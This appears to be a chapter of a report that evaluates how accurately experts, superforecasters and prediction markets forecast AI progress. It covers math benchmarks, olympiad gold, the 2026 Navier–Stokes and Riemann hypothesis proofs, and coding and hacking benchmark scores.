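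Some forecasters learned quickly from the first year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023 and compared them with those on Metaculus. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly more progress than he did and was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and did reasonably well on MATH, but their range for MMLU was again far too low.

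*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the whole 2021–2023 experiment as systematic underestimation by experts and superforecasters. It quotes Steinhardt's statement that scores fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions, but he was describing the first year. Two exam scores are too few to prove that Metaculus was skilled in the second year, but they show that a crowd could predict AI exam scores accurately a year ahead.

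### The tournament's exam forecasts

The XPT continued until October 2022, so its participants could also have learned from the MATH surprise. They forecast 2024 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages, and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Forecasting Research Institute has since published the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

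| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' exam forecasts were too low but not terrible, and their 43.5% was hardly a miss. The superforecasters' forecasts of 7.2% and 9.3% are harder to excuse. Still, the same general improvement in language models raised all three exam scores, so a forecaster who underestimated it would be wrong on all three.

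Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing about a recent result. In the tournament's first round, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Google had published that summer. They raised their forecasts a lot by the final round, after other participants pointed out the result. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The experts' final median for MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's own forecast, but their 95th percentile was 95%, which means they considered a near-perfect score unlikely.

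Steinhardt compared the two groups in 2023, before their questions had resolved, by using newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the results. He ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and the actual results later gave the same ranking.

### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems, each worth up to seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had earned 35 of the 42 points within those time limits, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved the same five problems and failed the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while three former medalists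 marked OpenAI's. A year earlier, Google had earned 28 points with more specialized systems that took longer than students are allowed.

The mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that results like these depend on the test conditions. A team that makes many attempts in parallel and submits only the best one will score higher than a student working alone. Differences in conditions make it hard to compare models with each other or with students. They matter less for the forecasts, which were mostly about whether an AI system would reach the medal score at all.

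XPT experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, for a squared error of (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives about 0.95. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The experts' median date for olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so the wait was a little over a third as long as the experts expected and less than a quarter as long as the superforecasters did. One large error doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since events with an 8.6% probability should happen about one time in twelve, but the three exam forecasts also underestimated progress.

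### A bet on smooth progress

The best-known bet on the olympiad grew out of an argument about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected mostly smooth progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought jumps more likely. In late 2021 they looked for an event they would predict differently. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at 4%.

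Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did (16% against 8%), so he would gain one bit of credit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 1.1 times the probability that Yudkowsky did (92% against 84%). By the same measure, the XPT experts gained almost two bits over the superforecasters on this question.

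Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four or five problems, and computers can solve by brute force many geometry and algebra problems that require insight from people. He thought the most likely route was a specialized theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. Google's 2024 result of 28 points was close to this scenario. He also doubted that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, and the problem that neither model solved in 2025 was of this kind.

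Christiano was right about which problems would be hard, but his probability of gold was too low. Yudkowsky did better, but he committed only to "at least 16%". Taken as exactly 16%, his forecast has a squared error of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano's. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and that of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The increases would be smaller if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. Before the 2025 results, he commented on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

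### Platforms and markets on the medal

The median Metaculus forecast for AI winning olympiad gold was 2043 in July 2021. It fell to 2029 by July 2022, 2028 by July 2023 and 2026 by July 2024, according to a history in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The forecast from the summer of 2022 was four years too late, but it was a year closer than that of the XPT experts and six years closer than that of the superforecasters.

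The comparison is a little unfair to Metaculus, because Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires a system that anyone can download and inspect, and neither winning model met that condition. Its median was July 2026 in the autumn of 2024 and April 2026 in early 2025. Shortly before the contest, the page for Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed a median of January 10, 2026 for gold by a publicly available language model. That forecast was reasonable, since the winning models weren't yet public.

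Manifold's market on the bet was much less steady. Soon after it opened in 2022, one trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40%. It stood at 69% around the time of Google's 2024 result, and traders were buying at 81% to 85% after OpenAI released its reasoning models. By July 12, 2025, days before the contest, it had fallen to 45%. The forecast had become less accurate despite months of extra information, with its squared error rising from 0.02 at 85% to 0.30 at 45%.

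The fall was reasonable. Some traders had hoped that a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, but Christiano said on Manifold that he would judge the bet by the 2025 contest alone. He also required that the system exist before the contest and that its developers not adjust it after seeing the problems. Public models were still poor at proofs. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 US olympiad. Traders were judging from these public models, while the companies were testing much better ones. The result surprised even some researchers at OpenAI.

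Other Manifold markets were also near even odds before the contest. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest and had its own rules, stood at 52% in one record. *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* listed a 58% chance of gold by the end of 2025 and 93% by 2028. At least for Manifold, these prices don't fit the claim in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that prediction markets put a low probability on gold that year.

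| Forecast made | Forecaster | Olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Metaculus | Median 2043 |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% by 2025 |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% by 2025 |
| July 2022 | Metaculus | Median 2029 |
| June to October 2022 | XPT experts | 8.6% by July 2025; median 2030 |
| June to October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% by July 2025; median 2035 |
| July 2024 | Metaculus | Median 2026 |
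| July 2024 | Manifold | 69% by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025, before the result | Manifold | 45% by the end of 2025 |

A market's outcome could depend more on its wording than on the event it was about. A real-money market with about $1 million in trades, recorded as Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, was meant to resolve "Yes" if an AI won gold by the end of the year. But its rules relied on two named prizes, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and neither had gone to OpenAI or Google. "No" shares traded at 99.9 cents, so anyone who graded forecasters by that price would conclude that AI had failed.

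A few individuals did better than the crowds. Mikhail Samin, who works on AI risk, says he bet in 2023 that AI would win gold by 2027, putting the chance above 70%. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another forecaster's wager against Michael Vassar, on terms like those of Metaculus but without the open-source condition. Both were right, but winners are more likely than losers to mention an old bet, so their success is weak evidence of how many others shared their view.

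The exact year in which AI reached gold may have depended on luck with the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. More than 15% of contestants solved the third problem, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous decade. With a harder third problem, both companies might have missed gold, and the Metaculus forecasts of 2026 might have looked perfect. But this kind of luck can move the date by only a year or two, which is too little to explain why the XPT medians were five and ten years too late.

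### Researchers and compute counters

ESPAI had no question about the olympiad. Its closest question was when AI could perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam, a difficult contest for university students in the United States and Canada. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents to the autumn 2023 survey expected to take more than ten years. The Putnam isn't among them, so researchers as a group gave AI at least even odds of reaching that level by about 2033. The expected date was roughly three years closer than in the 2022 survey, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from five years further away to eleven years closer, so opinion may not have moved.

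Olympiad gold in 2025 doesn't by itself meet ESPAI's Putnam milestone, which requires AI to match the very best contestants. The two models scored at about the 92nd percentile at the olympiad, where some students had perfect scores. But AI systems went on to solve open research problems in 2026, so the Putnam was almost certainly feasible by then. The surveyed researchers' forecast was several years too late if their even-odds date was close to 2033, and about right if it was closer to 2026.

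In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that "the next generation or two" of models would beat GPQA, a set of science questions written by people with doctorates. The best score was then about 60%, and he put the score of experts in the relevant field at about 80%. OpenAI's o1 reached 78% that September, and several models passed 80% in 2025. He was right about a year ahead, but this doesn't show much about whether counting OOMs works, because o1 improved mainly after OpenAI trained it to reason step by step. He would call that unhobbling, which he leaves out of his count of OOMs.

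Some observers compared the olympiad result with a different trend, the time that problems take humans to solve. Wei notes that top humans need about 0.1 minutes per problem on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), 1 minute on MATH, 10 minutes on the AIME (a US contest) and 100 minutes at the IMO. One mathematician wrote that AI was solving problems of about an hour and a half right when METR's time horizons predicted. This is suggestive, but METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, and the comparison appeared after the result. None of these observers had published a date for olympiad gold that could be checked against the result.

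### Accuracy across all topics

The XPT's AI results look unusual compared with its overall results. On the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. All the groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat the trend-extending algorithm or one that assumed nothing would change.

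On the AI questions, experts on average gave the outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The climate questions help explain how the two groups could still end up equal. The table gives their median forecasts for 2024.

| Quantity in 2024 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
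| CO₂ captured directly from the air, millions of tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI. Averaging over all topics partly hides both differences. It also partly hides the errors of the no-change algorithm, which did well overall but would have predicted that the MATH score would stay at about 50%.

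Another problem is that few AI experts answered some of the questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* shows that only five domain experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and nine gave a date for advanced AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters on each question. If the benchmark questions had similarly few experts, one or two unusually bullish people could have moved the experts' figures a good deal. The XPT is therefore fairly strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI, but weaker evidence that AI experts in general would have done better.

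The tournament's organizers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so the XPT vindicated neither people who fear AI nor people who dismiss the danger. But the test used accuracy on every subject, from hydrogen prices to the MATH benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the people who were most accurate about AI had different views on AI risk.

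*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would give each group far more AI questions than the XPT did. The questions would need to cover more than exams, because forecasters had been too optimistic about altered images and, on Metaculus before 2023, about AI.

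## Open problems in mathematics

Forecasters made predictions about problems that nobody had solved, as well as about olympiad problems, whose answers the organizers know in advance. Their predictions about unsolved problems were the furthest off of any in the period.

Many of the forecasts about open problems concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman was the first to solve one, in 2002 and 2003. The other six were still open in August 2026, and by the end of November AI had solved two of them.

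### Expert surveys

In autumn 2023, ESPAI respondents gave AI even odds of being able to "prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" by about 2045, 22 years ahead. They gave it even odds of solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050, 27 years ahead. Grace and colleagues list 39 tasks, and none of the others has a later date than these two. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home sooner, in 17 years.

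These dates are for when the tasks become "feasible" in ESPAI's sense, meaning that a leading lab could achieve them within a year if it tried. Respondents were therefore not allowing for delays by journals or prize committees. The first task comes from the 2016 survey, and its full wording there was stricter, requiring AI to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to think of the theorems itself.

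In 2025, LEAP asked experts about a looser event, that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, a quarter gave it more than 81%, and another quarter gave it less than 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

A 60% chance by 2040 implies only a small chance in 2026. Spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to about 6% a year, and an 81% chance comes to about 10% a year. Most experts probably expected AI to improve over time, so they would have given the first year a lower chance than that. The panel's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, was a score of 75% by 2030. Experts who expected that score in 2030 are unlikely to have expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

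### Platforms and markets

| Forecast made | Site | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes it | Median December 2033 |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves one before 2030 | 31% |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median April 2044 |
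| November 2025 | Metaculus | Anyone solves another Millennium problem | Median September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | AI is the one to solve the next Millennium problem | 38% |
| February 2026 | Manifold | Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 25% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median 2035 |

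The 1% forecast, from a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, was right. Nearly all the others predicted too late a date, and one became less accurate as the event approached. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a 39% chance of success before 2030. By June 2026, three months before OpenAI announced its first Millennium result, the forecast had fallen to 26.5%. Only 17 people had made forecasts on that question, so a few of them could have caused the drop.

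The forecasts also contradicted each other. In July 2025, the page for casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) listed a Metaculus median of April 2044 for the Riemann hypothesis. That November, the page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) listed a forecast of December 2059 from a different Metaculus question. The same page listed a forecast of September 2031 for the next Millennium solution by anyone, with a one-in-four chance of one before October 2028. Yet the best crowd forecast of the group, on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, was at 58% when the question stopped taking forecasts.

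Prices on Manifold were similar to most of the Metaculus forecasts. The market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. Octagon AI, which summarizes market prices, reported in April 2026 that unnamed markets put the chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved at 17% before 2029 and 33% before 2030.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came much closer. In January 2025, he predicted a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within a year to a year and a half, according to the description of the Manifold market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. He was off by about two months, but he was talking about his own company's work, and OpenAI solved the problem first. In March 2026, the market gave DeepMind's team a 13% chance of publishing a result by 2027.

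### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with the speed at some point in the fluid growing without limit in a finite time. Proving any one of the four statements in Clay's official description settles the problem, either by showing that the flow always stays smooth (A and B) or by showing that it can break down (C and D).

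OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, proves statements C and D of the official problem description. It shows that a smooth force can make a fluid that starts at rest form a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

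OpenAI's staff managed the search, giving different statements to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems. They also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. OpenAI says these ideas all came from the agents' own intermediate results. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying "We didn't expect it to solve any" of the six open problems the company tried.

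Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The pair had shown how to build a breakdown by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but their method needed a force that was not smooth, which the official problem doesn't allow. According to Quanta, the agents found a way to make the force smooth.

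A second team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems with help from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumors about theirs. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This matters a great deal for who deserves credit but less for the forecasts, because the LEAP question counted AI assistance and ESPAI asked only what a lab could build.

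### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a known estimate. It is equivalent to the statement that all the zeros of a certain function, except some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a partial result that Claude had found when the company asked it to try the full problem. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of Claude's approaches to the hypothesis itself. He was judging only those approaches, and the eventual proof took another route. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16.

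On November 20, Alpöge announced the proof, which also covers a generalization of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied several of the steps that surprised him most. As Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, an expert guided this work over months, while most of the results OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt each.

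Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could have checked that line by line, so confidence in the proof rests on software. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

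- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contained no hidden assumptions.
- Lean's kernel, the small program that has the final say on each step, accepted every file.
- A second kernel, which other programmers wrote independently, also found no errors.

The remaining risk is that the code proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that separate tools matched the proof's conclusion to the statement in Lean's community library. The two organizations that maintain Lean and the library endorsed the proof on November 21. The proof is correct, but mathematicians will need much longer to understand why it works.

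Days before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for the solution was 2035, and as recently as July it was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date, so the crowd's real view was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. But outdated predictions can't explain the whole error. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before the announcement.

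### How the results fit the questions

The Navier–Stokes problem fits ESPAI's description of a long-standing unsolved problem. The proof came just under three years after the survey, so progress was about nine times as fast as the respondents' even-odds date implied. The error is larger under a strict reading of "feasible", which covers any task a leading lab could complete in less than a year. OpenAI had the proof on September 5, 2026, so the task was feasible by September 2025, two years after the survey, and progress was about 14 times as fast as forecast. On the MATH benchmark, the best-known earlier miss, progress was about four times as fast as forecast.

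The task about publishable theorems is harder to judge. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the decades-old Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, according to Torres. Producing that many, mostly from single prompts, looks routine and close to autonomous. But mathematicians had already posed most of these problems, and the 2016 wording required AI to generate the theorems too. By the shorter wording that Grace and colleagues report, AI has done the task about 19 years early.

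Both Millennium results easily meet LEAP's criterion of "solve or substantially assist". The median expert thought this was 60% likely to happen by 2040, and it happened about a year after the survey.

The wording of the Metaculus and Manifold questions makes more difference:

- **AI working independently, with journal publication.** Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof. The Navier–Stokes proof has a better claim to independence but would still need to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.
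- **The Riemann hypothesis by 2028.** In February 2026, traders on *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 20% to a human–AI collaboration, 3% to AI alone and 75% to no proof. Collaboration is what happened, but the rules require publication in a prestigious journal. If reviewers take too long over 17 million lines of code, "no proof" could still win.
- **OpenAI proves the Riemann hypothesis first.** Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3% in March 2026. The low price was right, but only because a mathematician at a different AI company found the proof.

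Clay's own process is slower still, requiring publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. On September 11 the institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld, but it still lists the problem as active. Some forecasters may have chosen later dates to allow for such delays. A delay of a few years could explain part of the error on those questions, but not a median of 2044 or 2050.

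### What the compute counters predicted

Neither *Situational Awareness* nor *AI 2027* gave a date for AI solving a famous open problem. Both expected AI to take over AI research by about 2027. A reader who believed that should have thought a Millennium Prize problem much more likely to be solved by then than Metaculus did, but neither work gave a probability. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem can't count as a success for Aschenbrenner or the AI Futures Project, because nobody would have counted it as their error if the problem had stayed open until 2030.

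### Why the forecasts were too late

The historical rate of solutions gave forecasters a very low starting estimate. On Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, one trader added up the ages of the problems, got 500 years with one solution, and concluded that each problem had a 1 in 500 chance of being solved in any year. With six problems and seven years left, that gave about a 9% chance of at least one solution before 2030. This estimate assumes that mathematicians will keep working at roughly the historical rate. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, about as many as a person working full-time for 440 years. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but a rate based on past human effort clearly didn't apply.

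Forecasters also had no trend to extend for a famous problem, which stays unsolved until someone solves it, unlike a benchmark score that rises from 20% to 40% to 60%. Even measurable partial progress can mislead. Claude's August result raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line, but Scientific American explains that raising it to 100% wouldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis, because a vanishingly small set of exceptions could remain. Forecasters who extended trends in AI's abilities, such as exam scores, still had to guess which score would be enough to solve an open problem.

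Many people also assumed that these problems needed ideas of a kind that AI couldn't produce. In September 2024, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. The two proofs suggest that this assumption was wrong. Much of what the AI needed already existed in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers and in decades of number theory, and by Alpöge's account, Claude also contributed ideas that were new to an expert.

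Machine checking probably helped too, though the evidence is less direct. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can verify, millions of times over, without paying a human grader. In Mowshowitz's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should work for anything with a definite test. But OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean, so checking the finished proof in Lean did not help them find it. Any benefit would have come earlier, in training or in checking smaller steps.

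Forecasters can't tell from these explanations how much to adjust their forecasts. After the Riemann proof, the price of a real-money bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

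## Benchmarks for coding, hacking and computer use

Researchers at first expected AI to learn programming more slowly than it did. In ESPAI's 2022 round, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by about 2027. GPT-4 could write them in March 2023. By the end of 2024, people were forecasting scores on much harder tests, and some of their forecasts were too high.

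The first AI Digest survey is the fullest record of these later forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most heard of the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter, so they don't represent AI experts or the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI, defined to cover only cognitive tasks, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly.

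### Forecasts and results for 2025

Respondents predicted the best score that any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five tests.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve code in seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real faults in public Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
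| Cybench | Solve 40 tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Do about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | Solve several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The multipliers average about 1.2, so AI improved slightly faster than the median respondent expected, assuming respondents expected steady progress through the year.

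A little over a third of respondents also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result. That is close to the ideal of 80%, but each test had only one result, so a single surprise could have made most of its ranges wrong.

The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 nearly matched the forecast of 1.1, partly because of which models happened to have a published score. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code the AI starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. Given eight hours, the median human expert scored 0.66 and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the 1.13, which covers only five of the seven problems. Nobody had published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better.

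OSWorld has a different problem, because its maintainers keep changing it. They altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. An AI score of 72.6% therefore doesn't show that AI had caught up with the computer science students who completed 72.4% of the original tasks, since many of the tasks had changed. Respondents with low forecasts thought OSWorld required AI to interpret images of the screen, which language models did poorly, but much of it turned out to be possible with text commands alone.

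### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Part of the error arose because the organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been half as large.

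Epoch AI looked for other causes in respondents' few dozen written explanations. Some respondents had stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies not to publish good results, because a model that scores well at hacking invites scrutiny. But Anthropic did publish its result. Cotra notes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up, which left out one of the original 40.

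The organizers' questions also appeared on forecasting sites, where small groups predicted the Cybench score more accurately. Eight people on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 70.3% in December 2024. Manifold, which was then trying out markets with small cash prizes, closed its market of the same name in February 2025. Prices at closing implied a median between 75% and 85%, a range that includes the actual score. With so few people involved, these results are weak evidence of either site's accuracy.

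Respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the top score reached only 81%. They argued that its tasks suited models trained to reason step by step, that companies tune their models for this test, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the scale. Epoch AI considers all three arguments sound and finds the shortfall puzzling. Faulty problems probably don't explain it, since they make up only 5% to 10% of the test. But in Epoch AI's own runs, all the models combined had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them together to reach the median forecast.

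A misleading starting score may have contributed here too. OpenAI reported 71.7% for its new model o3 in December 2024, and the survey's reference figures later included it. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. A working programmer can't use a hidden test to choose the best of five fixes. Under their rules, the record was 62% at the end of December and 70% by May. Anyone who started from 71.7% was about ten points too high, whereas Cybench forecasters had started ten points too low. Other respondents still used the old figure of 55%, which should have pulled the median down.

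Small groups on Metaculus made very different forecasts for SWE-bench. In December 2024, five people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* had a median forecast of 79.8%, about a point below the result. Two months later, ten people forecast 94.2% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a copy of the question from an AI safety student group at Harvard. The median on the student group's RE-Bench question, Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), was also too high, at 1.45. The main question, Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), ended too low, at 0.93.

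### The effect of o3

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so forecasts from before and after the news can be compared. They changed most for FrontierMath, where OpenAI reported a jump in the best score from 2% to 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the 24% score exceeded that forecast before 2025 had begun. After the announcement, the median was about 10 points too high.

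The survey's overall median of 40% fell between these two groups' forecasts, and neither group was close to the actual 40.7%. According to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before o3 was announced and 275 answered after. With a different mix of early and late answers, the median would have missed. If OpenAI had waited until February to announce o3, FrontierMath would probably have been the survey's worst underestimate instead of one of its best forecasts.

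Other crowds reacted more strongly. In February 2025, the median forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. That month, traders on the cash version of Manifold's question of the same name gave a 59% chance that the best score would be at least 50%. By October, traders on Manifold's play-money version had shifted toward lower scores and gave a 57% chance of a score below 35%, although they only had to predict a few months ahead.

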